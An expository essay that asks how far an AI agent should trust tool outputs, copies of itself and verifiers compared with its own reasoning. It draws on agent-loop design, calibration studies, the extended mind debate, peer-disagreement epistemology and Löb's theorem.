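# Should AI Agents Treat Tool Outputs and Copies of Themselves as Their Own Reasoning?

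## What counts as an agent's own reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reasons about a task, acts through software tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the results, and continues until it has an answer. Much of what it relies on therefore comes from outside its own step-by-step reasoning, including from tools, other running copies of the same model, and verifiers, which are procedures such as proof checkers and software tests that accept or reject a result. How far the agent should trust this material, compared with what it works out itself, is partly an engineering problem and partly an old problem in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. People face the same problem because, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, nobody has the time or capacity to master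 every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others.

### One figure in a report

Suppose a bus company asks an agent to calculate the percentage increase in passenger trips from 2024 to 2025 for its annual report. The agent reasons that it needs the two yearly totals, and that the increase is the difference divided by the earlier total. It queries the company's database, which returns 4.0 million trips for 2024 and 4.6 million for 2025. It runs a line of code to do the division and gets 0.15. It then starts a copy of itself, passes on the question and the two totals, and asks for a check. The copy replies that 15% is right. Finally, the agent runs a test that adds up the twelve monthly figures for each year and compares the sums with the yearly totals. The test passes, and the agent writes "15%".

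The model could have done that division unaided, but developers often prefer code. For example, *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, prompts all its agents to use code when they need to calculate values.

Research agents combine the same elements on a much larger scale. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra work on open conjectures in geometric analysis, with web search, numerical and symbolic computation, and parallel copies acting as researchers and reviewers. The team accepted a claimed solution only after a separate instance had checked it, then had the proofs formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

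### How everything ends up in one text

The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop, passes messages and stores notes. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt, a list of items such as instructions, tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The scaffold carries out any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer without a tool call. The loop is simple enough that *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) fits a complete one into 18 lines of code.

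The model's context is all the text it can read at a given moment. After the database query in the bus example, the context holds the company's request, the model's reasoning about what it needs, the query, and the two totals. Codex stores these as items in one list and gives each a type, such as "reasoning", "function_call" or "function_call_output". Each request Codex sends to the model is self-contained, so the scaffold resends the whole list every time. The model's earlier reasoning therefore reaches its next step in the same way as the database's reply.

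A copy's report also takes this route. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents a software kit in which a helper's final response returns to the main agent as a tool result, and tool results travel in the same type of message as user input. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) likewise starts and stops helpers through the interface it uses for files, shell commands and web search. Developers have a practical reason to build systems this way. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tool calls with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as peers.

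An agent's own reasoning is only the part of its context that the model itself produced in the current run, since by the end everything is in the context. In the example, that part is the plan, the formula, and the decisions to query, compute and check. It differs from the rest in its provenance, the record of where a statement came from and how it was produced. Labels preserve some of that record, but it can be lost when the context fills up and the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary. The summary may then put a total from the database and one of the model's guesses in the same sentence.

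In *Position*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) draw the line somewhat differently. They say internal reasoning reorganizes information the agent already has in its parameters or context, while external tools bring in new information or change something in the world. The two definitions classify the code step differently. The interpreter produced the 15%, but that figure followed from the two totals, so in one sense it wasn't new information. When deciding how much to trust a result, it seems better to classify it by what produced it, because an interpreter and a language model make different mistakes on the same division.

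### Copies, subagents and verifiers

A copy is another running instance of the same model. It has the same weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds) but may have a different context. A subagent is any model that does part of a task at an agent's request and reports back, so it may or may not be a copy. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a developer can set a subagent's model to "inherit", which makes it a copy of the agent that started it, or can name a different model.

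What the copy has read matters as much as the fact that it is a copy. By default, Anthropic's subagents start without the main agent's conversation, with only the instructions the main agent writes for them and some standing material about the project. A "fork" starts with the whole conversation so far. In the bus example, a fresh copy that receives only the question and the two totals can catch a mistake in the division, but it can't notice that the agent queried the wrong table. A fork could notice, but it would also have read the reasoning that led to the wrong table. The advantage of a fresh reviewer, according to course slides from UT Austin, is that it did not choose the implementation, so criticizing the implementation does not contradict its own work.

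Different things can fill the role of verifier. In the bus example, the sum of the monthly figures is a verifier, and so is the copy, because the agent asked it to accept or reject the answer.

### Putting numbers on belief

The epistemic weight of a statement is how much it should change the agent's beliefs. Log-odds measure this change better than probabilities do, because moving from a probability of 0.90 to 0.99 takes much more evidence than moving from 0.80 to 0.90, even though the probability changes less. The log-odds of a claim with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it is true and the probability that it is false.

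| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

If the agent should be 80% sure of the 4.6 million figure before the test and 90% sure after finding that the monthly figures add up, the test has a weight of 0.81, the difference between log-odds of 2.20 and 1.39. Going from 90% to 99% would take a weight of 2.40, about three times as much. Negative log-odds mean that a claim is more likely false than true.

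Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures it in two ways. The calibration gap is average stated confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a positive gap means overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. An agent that claims 90% confidence on ten answers and gets seven right has a calibration gap of 0.2 and a Brier score of 0.25. Claiming 50% on every answer would give it the same Brier score.

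### Membership, evidence and obedience

Three questions about outside results are easy to confuse: whether the process that produced a result is part of the agent, how much the result should change the agent's beliefs, and whether the agent should follow any instructions the result contains.

The question of what belongs to an agent comes up most naturally with memory. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) studies agents that can read and write a store at every step of their reasoning. It argues that fast access makes a store eligible to be part of the agent's mind, but how the loop is wired decides whether it is. Philosophers have debated people's notebooks in similar terms, under the name of the extended mind. But even if the bus company's database passed this test and counted as part of the agent, the 4.6 million figure would be no more accurate, just as people's own memories can be wrong.

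Whether an agent should obey a source is also separate from how much it should believe that source. The manager who ordered the report can tell the agent to print whole percentages, and the agent should comply. If she also recalls that trips rose by 20%, her recollection is weak evidence against the database, whatever her rank. The database may deserve a great deal of trust about passenger numbers, but it has no authority to give orders, even if someone has typed one into a comment field.

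Agent software can blur the distinction between authority and evidence. Bolin writes that in Codex the role attached to each item in the initial prompt indicates how much weight its content should get, and lists the roles in descending priority: system, developer, user, assistant. This makes sense as an order of authority, but using it to rank evidence would put the manager's recollection above anything the model had worked out, because the model's own messages have the lowest role.

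### Why "the same weight" sets no fixed level

The reliability of an agent's own reasoning varies widely from one area to another, so saying that a good tool or a copy deserves the same weight as that reasoning doesn't settle how much weight to give their outputs as evidence.

Khaitan and colleagues had the model pick conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only 9, or 10.3%. The forecasts therefore overstated the odds by a factor of about 14. They were still useful for ranking the problems. When a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The forecasts were about a whole campaign with tools and reviewers, on problems that mathematicians had not resolved, so the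 10% success rate doesn't measure the model's reasoning in general.

Results are very different on more ordinary work. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications. Working alone at maximum effort, they passed 89% and 89.8% of the interface tests, respectively. These are different models from the one in the conjecture study, and passing part of an application's tests is easier than proving a theorem. An agent's reliability depends on what it is asked to do and how long the task is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, describes models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

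An agent can only partly correct for this by consulting its own confidence, and how much that helps also varies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, all older than those above. Nearly all did well on multi-step calculations and were suitably confident. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was far too confident about spatial puzzles and exact words from well-known books, and five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than a guesser who always claims 25%. The paper's main finding, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, is weaker than it sounds because the two models tie at 0.103. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how models judge an author's age, found that the stated confidence of five out of six frontier models either carried no information about whether they were right or tended to be higher when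 they were wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in agents as the conjecture study did, with confidence consistently above the success rate but still useful for ranking.

"The same weight" is therefore ambiguous in two ways. First, it could mean the weight the agent actually gives its own reasoning or the weight that reasoning deserves. If an overconfident agent uses the weight it actually gives, it will trust its sources too much, as well as itself. Second, the phrase doesn't specify which piece of reasoning to compare with. The model's division of 0.6 by 4.0 is almost certainly correct, but its assumption that the "trips" column counts a journey with one change of bus as one trip may be little better than a guess. There is no obvious reason to give the database's total the same weight as one rather than the other.

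### The candidate answers

Four general policies are on offer.

- Equal treatment: the agent ignores where a statement came from and gives an outside result whatever weight it would give the same statement had it reasoned its way there.
- Priority for its own reasoning: the agent gives extra weight to what it has worked out, because it can inspect those steps and can't inspect what happened inside a tool or a copy.
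- Priority for outside evidence: the agent defers to databases, programs and tests when they conflict with its reasoning, because they are in contact with facts that the model can only recall or guess.
- Weight by reliability and independence: the agent weighs every statement, its own included, by how often that kind of source is right on that kind of question, and by how much it adds to what the agent's other sources have already established.

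Wang and colleagues come close to the first when they write that neither reasoning nor acting "should be privileged a priori", but their subject is when to call a tool (only when internal reasoning can't do the job reliably), not how far to believe its output. Marchal and colleagues use reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it reliably tracks the truth, to address when people should trust AI systems. The same standard can be applied to an agent's own sources, where it supports the reliability half of the fourth policy.

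The claim about independence needs a separate argument, which the bus company example can provide. Suppose that in July 2025 the database began to count a change of bus as a second trip. The 4.6 million figure would then be too high, but the code would still return 0.15, the copy would still approve, and the monthly figures would still add up, because all three started from numbers in the same database.

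## Does one's own reasoning deserve special trust?

Inspecting the steps of an argument gives one a reason to trust it, whether it is one's own or a stranger's proof written out in full. People who trust their own reasoning over outside sources often say that they can inspect their own steps, but this doesn't justify giving priority to one's own reasoning as such. That requires the stronger claim that a conclusion deserves extra trust because it is one's own.

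### Otto's notebook

One way to defend this claim is to say that we should trust whatever is inside the mind by default, but need a reason to trust anything outside it. Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that the mind extends further than most people think. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

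This rests on what philosophers now call the parity principle, which holds that if part of the world works in a way we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process. Clark and Chalmers illustrate the principle with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including selecting the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players often turn shapes on the screen just to see whether they would fit. If a brain implant did the turning, it would seem natural to call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

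They don't conclude that everything a person consults is part of the mind. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a clear case:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

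Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, is necessary, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They think the internet would fail several of the conditions for most people. A spouse who remembers all the names might meet them.

The best-known critics of this view are Adams and Aizawa, who restate their case in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They accuse its supporters of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of inferring that something is part of a mind just because it interacts closely with one. Clark's reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, quotes their joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Adams and Aizawa also hold that cognition involves "nonderived content", or representations that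 don't get their meaning from how people use or interpret them. Ink in a notebook seems to fail this test, because it means something only to those who can read it. Piredda (2017), who sides with Clark and Chalmers in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, explains that Adams and Aizawa accept that extended cognition is logically possible but deny that it actually occurs.

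The pencil example is a fair objection to the parts of *The Extended Mind* that rely on two-way interaction alone. It is less effective against the case of Otto, which depends on his notebook playing the same role as a memory, because a pencil doesn't play that role for a mathematician. The point about content is harder to answer because it identifies a difference between Otto and Inga other than where their information is stored.

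The question of trust doesn't depend on who is right. Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is just like Otto except that he once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. On their view, he believes that the museum is on 51st Street. His notebook meets all four conditions for being part of the mind, yet he walks to the wrong place, because those conditions are about access and use. Clark and Chalmers require "reliable coupling", which means that the resource is there when the person needs it, but it can still be full of errors. The third condition makes those errors harder to catch, because someone who automatically endorses an entry won't check it.

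### The belief-downloader

Perhaps ownership matters in some other way. Many philosophers accept a principle called Conservatism, which says that believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it. The principle is attractive because people forget the evidence for their beliefs. In *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, Christensen (2000) gives the example of his belief that India has more people than the United States. He can't remember how he learned this, and if he gave up every belief whose source he had forgotten, he would lose most of what he learned in his education.

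Christensen agrees that he should keep the belief, but not because it is his. He has been to school, reads newspapers and has family connections with India, so he probably formed it in a reliable way. If he had decided on a whim that his unborn child was a girl, he would have no reason to keep believing it just because he already did.

A defender of Conservatism could reply that the principle applies only when one has no reason to think a belief defective. To test this version, Christensen imagines a device called a belief-downloader. He imagines being an amateur with many beliefs about fish who meets a professional ichthyologist. The device scans their brains until it finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree, replaces his belief with hers, and turns itself off. He doesn't know beforehand which belief it will replace, so he has no reason to suspect any particular one. It still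 seems rational for him to use it. If the other person knew less about fish than he did, using it would be irrational. If they were equally well informed, Christensen thinks it would make no epistemic difference whether he used it.

The last case is the important one because if owning a belief counted for anything, it should decide the matter when nothing else does, and he should refuse to use the downloader on an equal. Christensen concludes that it counts for nothing, because rational belief aims at accuracy and who holds a belief has no bearing on whether it is true. Under his Principle of Epistemic Impartiality, the considerations that determine what it would be rational for someone to believe give no special status to the person's present opinions "on the basis of their belonging to the agent".

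The person in the example may have a reason unrelated to ownership not to use the device, because the new belief could clash with others they keep. Christensen therefore restricts the example to isolated facts, such as a memorized belief that there are 17 species of trout. But the person would also remember having believed something else until a moment ago, which would be evidence against the new belief, and he has no similar fix for that. The argument also relies on the reader sharing his intuition about equals, and one reader of an early draft did not.

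A person can be impartial between their own beliefs and other people's and still rely mostly on their own, because those are usually the only ones available. Christensen believes that pickerel are bigger than mackerel, and until he asks his equally expert friend, he has only that belief to rely on. Once he learns that the friend believes the opposite, and neither has better support for his view, he should consider the two possibilities equally likely.

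### Other selves

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden reaches a similar conclusion from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a woman steps into a teletransporter in New York. It vaporizes her and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate, or both, would be the same person as the woman in New York. But to work out what the duplicate in Los Angeles should believe about quantum mechanics, we need to know only what evidence she has. If that is right, rules of rational belief shouldn't mention personal identity. Hedden proposes that a person should treat her opinions about what she believes at other times the same way she treats her opinions about what other people believe.

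Identity can still matter as evidence. If you hear the same thing from what seem to be two people, then learn they were one person, the second statement loses most of its value as evidence. Hedden attributes this to the statements' common cause, and notes that the same thing happens with two different people if one heard the news from the other.

The main rival to this view of other selves is the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984. It concerns the beliefs a person expects to have later. If *P*₀ is her present probability function and *P*₁ is the one she will have at a later time, the principle requires that for every claim *H*,

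*P*₀(*H* | *P*₁(*H*) = *n*) = *n*.

In words, her present probability for *H*, given that she will later give it probability *n*, should also be *n*. This is often sensible. Hedden imagines an envelope containing your blood test results. If you know you will be optimistic about your health after you open it, you should be optimistic already.

Van Fraassen supported Reflection with a betting argument, and Hedden gives a version with numbers. Let *E* be the claim that tomorrow you will give *H* a probability of 0.65. Today you give *E* a probability of 0.5, and you give *H* a probability of 0.75 supposing *E* is true. This violates Reflection, which requires 0.65. A bookmaker offers you Bets 1 and 2 today and, if *E* is true, Bet 3 tomorrow. Each bet looks exactly fair to you at the time, so the bookmaker adds a cent to each day's offer to make it attractive.

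| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E* and *H* true | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| *E* true, *H* false | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |
| *E* false | $0 | −$5 | none | −$5 |

Whatever happens, you lose a cent or two less than $5. Hedden replies that two different people with these opinions would lose the same amount between them, and nobody would call either of them irrational. The argument works only if one person's opinions at different times have to agree in a way that different people's opinions don't, which is the point in dispute. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, agree that rationality doesn't generally require people to remain coherent over time, but argue that there is rational pressure to do so in particular cases.

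Reflection also has clear counterexamples, and Elga (2006) discusses two in *Reflection and Disagreement*. Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and sure that he can drive perfectly. Joe, who had sushi for breakfast, expects that in a year he will have forgotten this and will doubt it. Neither man's expectation gives him a reason to adopt his future opinion now.

Elga argues that Joe should believe what his future self would believe if it had its lost information back, because that self is still thinking clearly. Elga calls this treating someone as a guru. If *P* is Joe's present probability function, *P*′ is one he might have in a year, and *X* is the extra information he has now, then *P*(*H* | I will have *P*′) should equal *P*′(*H* | *X*). This gives the right answer because *X* includes a vivid memory of the sushi. Bob's future self has bad judgment that no added information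 would repair, so Elga thinks Bob should defer to that self only in part or not at all. Elga writes that complete deference is rarely reasonable, whether to a future self or to anyone else.

These restrictions leave little of the special connection between a person and her future selves. Elga uses a weather forecaster to introduce the idea of a guru, and the idea applies to the forecaster in the same way as to Joe. Hedden replaces Reflection with Expert Deference, the rule that you should adopt the probabilities of anyone you believe is rational and has all your evidence and more. Future selves often meet this description, which explains why Reflection looked plausible.

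### Memory, testimony and computer proof

Memory raises the same question about earlier selves. When Inga recalls an address she learned last year, she could be taking the word of the person she was then. David Barnett examines this idea, which he calls the diary model, in "Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?" (2015). On this model, memory gives people evidence of what they once judged, and they infer from it what is probably true, as they might when reading an old diary.

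Barnett rejects the model. He argues that memory and a diary work differently psychologically, and that this difference affects justification. Someone who remembers a museum's address normally just believes that the museum is there. She doesn't first discover that she used to think so and then ask whether she was reliable. Clark and Chalmers similarly hold that Otto doesn't treat his notebook as a witness, and that the flow of information from its pages to his brain is more like introspection than perception.

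Tyler Burge also compares memory with testimony, but he treats testimony as more like memory. By the last line of a long proof, a mathematician relies on memory for the earlier lines, yet "my memory is reliable" is not one of the premises. As Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, Burge thinks memory here is purely preservative. It keeps a belief available and "adds no force to a justification or entitlement". He argues that accepting what another person says can work the same way, so that the hearer takes over the speaker's belief. An entitlement, in Burge's sense, is a right to rely on a source without having a reason for thinking it reliable, and it lapses when there are strong enough reasons for doubt.

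In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), Burge denies that we are entitled to understand a clock's output as an assertion or any other expression of reason. A person therefore can't trust a clock the way she trusts a speaker, and needs experience of clocks to know that they keep time.

A computer that proves a theorem falls somewhere between the two. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that no neighboring regions match, using a computer to check a list of cases too long for people to work through. Some philosophers concluded that mathematicians knew this theorem only empirically, as physicists know the results of experiments. Burge disagreed in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes his work on computer-aided proof as extending his account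 of relying on other people's words. If Burge is right, a mathematician can have a priori warrant for a theorem (warrant that doesn't rest on sense experience) even though a machine carried out the steps. She would rely on the machine as a resource for reason, much as she relies on her memory of line 3 of a proof when she gets to line 40.

Burge's view extends default trust well beyond the self, but it mainly concerns the kind of warrant people have rather than how strong that warrant is. A purely preservative memory also preserves mistaken beliefs. If the program has a bug, the resulting belief is false whether its warrant was a priori or empirical.

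Default trust in memory can also disappear quickly, as in an example Hedden takes from Frank Arntzenius. The guardians of Shangri La toss a fair coin to decide your route there. If it lands heads, you go by the mountains and keep your memories. If it lands tails, you go by the sea, and when you arrive the guardians replace your memory of the sea with a false memory of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. You should be certain of your route while you are looking at them, but Hedden argues that your confidence should fall to 0.5 once you arrive, because you would have the same memory either way. Your memory is accurate and your own, but you have no evidence that distinguishes it from a false one. Some philosophers would say that you still know which way you came, but it is hard to see how you could defend that claim to a traveler who came by the sea and remembers the mountains just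 as vividly.

### Two thermometers

The hardest case for impartiality is a direct conflict between one's own present judgment and someone else's. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), White says that he treats another person as a thermometer when he uses that person's beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. He asks whether he should treat himself the same way, as a third party looking at two thermometers would. If so, it seems that he can't reasonably trust his own convictions over the other person's unless he already had reason to think himself more reliable.

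If two sources make their errors independently, the weight each deserves depends only on how reliable it is, even when one of the sources is you. Suppose that two horses seem equally likely to win a race, and that you and a friend are each right 80% of the time about such finishes. Your judgment that Horse A won adds 1.39 to the log-odds that it did, and your friend's judgment that Horse B won subtracts 1.39. The total is zero, so you should be 50% sure that Horse A won. If you were right 90% of the time, the total would be 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, and you should be about 69% sure.

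Elga calls this result the equal weight view and defends it by asking what would follow if it were false. Suppose you have no reason to think yourself a better judge than your friend, but you are entitled to be 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree. After 20 disagreements, treated as independent, you should be about 95% sure that you were right in more than half of them. You would have become nearly certain that you are the better judge without ever finding out who won a race. Elga thinks this is absurd, and he seems right.

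Elga uses the same argument against what he calls the right-reasons view, which he finds in Thomas Kelly's work. On this view, if you assessed the evidence correctly and your friend did not, you may keep your opinion and your friend should revise theirs. Elga replies that even if you were the more accurate judge, comparing your verdicts with your friend's would give you no evidence of it.

In *Not just a truthometer* (2010), Enoch argues that people cannot and should not treat themselves merely as instruments with a certain probability of tracking the truth, and that the temptation to do so is the main motivation for the equal weight view. You have to judge your friend's reliability from her record as it appears to you. If you have good reason to believe that Horse A won and she says Horse B did, then from your perspective she has just made a mistake. You lower your estimate of her reliability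 because Horse A won, not because you assume that you are the better judge.

This is a good description of how deliberation feels from the inside. If you are wondering which horse won, you can't just replace that question with one about your success rate, because you still have to decide what that rate is and whether it applies to this race. But it doesn't follow that your own view should count for more than your friend's. Your friend can reason in the same way about you, and you know that she can. Machuca (2024) adds that in real disputes people have limited or inaccurate information about their own standing as well as their opponent's, so self-trust can rarely break a tie in their favor.

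Many philosophers nevertheless resist the equal weight view. According to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), the broader family of views that includes it has received largely negative attention since its introduction. Elga himself lists two consequences that look bad. The first is that the view seems to require people to suspend judgment on nearly every controversial question. He denies that this follows, because people who disagree about one moral or political question usually disagree about many related ones, so they often have no neutral ground on which to count each other as equals. The second is that if 99 equally competent people have considered an issue, your own careful thinking about it seems to count for only one part in a hundred. This seems less troubling than he suggests, at least if the other 99 reached their conclusions independently. White uses considerations about probability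 to suggest that our predicament as thermometers may not be as bad as it looks.

Favoring yourself is clearly right in one kind of case. Suppose you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner. You get $28 and she gets $280. You should be confident that she made the mistake, even if you are usually equally good at arithmetic. Elga can accept this because, on his view, your confidence should depend on everything you know about the circumstances of the disagreement except the disputed reasoning itself. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if her answer ever struck you as insane, she would probably be wrong. But you lose this advantage if you learn that your answer strikes her as equally insane, and that each of you has had to back down in about half of your past disputes like this. Your advantage came from extra information about your own side. People often have such information,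 including how carefully they worked and how tired they were, and it can count against them as well as for them.

### The regress argument

A more general argument for putting your own reasoning first is that you need it to check any other source. To find out whether a weather forecaster is reliable, you have to compare her forecasts with the weather, using your own eyes, memory and arithmetic. You can check those too, but only by using them again or by using your other faculties. The checking has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops you are relying on your own judgment. It seems to follow that trust in an outside source always depends on trust in yourself and can never exceed it.

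Richard Foley made a related argument about future selves, which Christensen discusses. Suppose a machine predicts that you will later believe the opposite of what you believe now, and you have no information about whether the beliefs it predicts tend to be true. Foley held that your present opinion has priority because only your present self can settle the conflict.

The first half of the regress argument is sound, and some default trust in one's own reasoning is unavoidable. Someone who gave her own reasoning no trust at all couldn't weigh evidence, including evidence that her reasoning was poor. Nor can anyone suspend all of their reasoning at once and examine it from outside. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explores how far people can treat their reasoning like any other instrument, and concludes that this approach can't coherently accommodate rational uncertainty about what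 rationality itself requires.

But the fact that a reasoner can't avoid trusting its own reasoning isn't evidence that the reasoning is reliable. Elga mentions an old objection to certain theories of knowledge, in which someone tries to establish that her color vision is reliable by looking at red walls. Each wall looks red, so she concludes that it is red, and then that her vision was right again. However many walls she looks at, she learns nothing about her vision's reliability. Using reasoning to certify itself is circular in the same way, and logicians have proved theorems about a version of this problem for reasoners that work by formal proof. So the regress argument shows that a reasoner must start with some trust in itself, but not how much.

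The second half of the argument fails. Christensen answers Foley by distinguishing between using beliefs because they are the only ones available and choosing them over others because they are one's own. Only the second violates impartiality. Even Foley allows that people should sometimes defer to a future self they consider more reliable, although they decide to do so from a present perspective that rejects what the future self believes. If a person can conclude from her own perspective that she should give up one of her opinions, then judging from that perspective doesn't commit her to favoring her own opinions.

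Your reasoning is more reliable on some tasks than on others, so you can be much better at choosing a weather forecaster than at forecasting the weather yourself. Suppose you are right about tomorrow's rain 60% of the time when you look at the sky. You have compared a forecaster's record with the weather and are 95% sure she is right 90% of the time. If you are wrong about her, her forecasts are no better than a coin toss. The chance that her next forecast is right is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 88%. You used your own reasoning to reach that figure, and it gives you grounds to trust her about the rain far more than you trust yourself.

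Your confidence in your choice of forecaster limits how far you should trust her. Elga points out that even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because no one should be certain of their own ability to identify good advisors. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident of snow, but if she were confident that it was going to rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy.

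## Why an agent that relies on proofs has trouble trusting a copy's proofs

Suppose an agent accepts a mathematical claim only when it has a proof, and a copy with the same axioms and rules of inference reports that it has proved a theorem. A result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents the agent from concluding "this is true" from "my copy has proved this", even though the agent would have accepted the same proof had it found it itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 paper on agents that build successors or rewrite their own code, and researchers now call it the Löbian obstacle.

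### Proofs about proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. Some of its axioms state that every number has a successor (the next number), that no two numbers share a successor, and that 0 isn't the successor of anything. Others define addition and multiplication. For every property that PA's language can express, an induction axiom states that if 0 has the property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic, so a computer can check it.

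PA is about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to describe proofs in it too. He gave every sentence and every proof a code number. Whether one number codes a proof of the sentence that another number codes is then a question of arithmetic, and a computer can settle it. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses this to build a provability predicate, a formula of arithmetic which means that some number codes a proof of a given sentence. For a sentence *A*, logicians abbreviate the formula as □*A*, which they read as "*A* is provable". If → stands for "if … then", the predicate meets three conditions:

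- (P1) If PA proves *A*, then PA proves □*A*, because it can verify any particular proof.
- (P2) PA proves □(*A* → *B*) → (□*A* → □*B*), because joining a proof of *A* → *B* to a proof of *A* gives a proof of *B*.
- (P3) PA proves □*A* → □□*A*, because the argument for P1 is itself one that PA can carry out.

The conditionals □*A* → *A*, taken together for every sentence *A*, amount to the claim that PA is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □*A* → *A* only for sentences *A* that it also proves.

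If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove the false sentence 3 × 5 = 35. The conditional "if PA proves that 3 × 5 = 35, then 3 × 5 = 35" is then true because its first half is false. But PA can't prove this conditional, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 3 × 5 = 35.

The proof of Löb's theorem resembles an old fallacy, Curry's paradox. Let *S* be the sentence "if *S* is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that *S* is true. Then the conditional holds and so does its first half, so Santa Claus exists. That reasoning shows that if *S* is true, Santa Claus exists, which is just what *S* states. So *S* is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true", which PA can't define for its own sentences, with "provable", which it can. A technique of Gödel's supplies a sentence *S* that PA proves equivalent to □*S* → *A*. If PA proves □*A* → *A*, then it proves each of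 these lines:

1. *S* ↔ (□*S* → *A*), by the choice of *S*.
2. *S* → (□*S* → *A*), which is half of line 1.
3. □(*S* → (□*S* → *A*)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □*S* → □(□*S* → *A*), from line 3 by P2.
5. □*S* → (□□*S* → □*A*), from line 4 by P2.
6. □*S* → □□*S*, by P3.
7. □*S* → □*A*, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □*A* → *A*, by assumption.
9. □*S* → *A*, from lines 7 and 8.
10. *S*, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □*S*, from line 10 by P1.
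12. *A*, from lines 9 and 11.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to get from □*A* to *A*. Löb's theorem quickly implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. To prove its consistency, PA would have to prove that □(0 = 1) is false. It would then prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 and so, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1.

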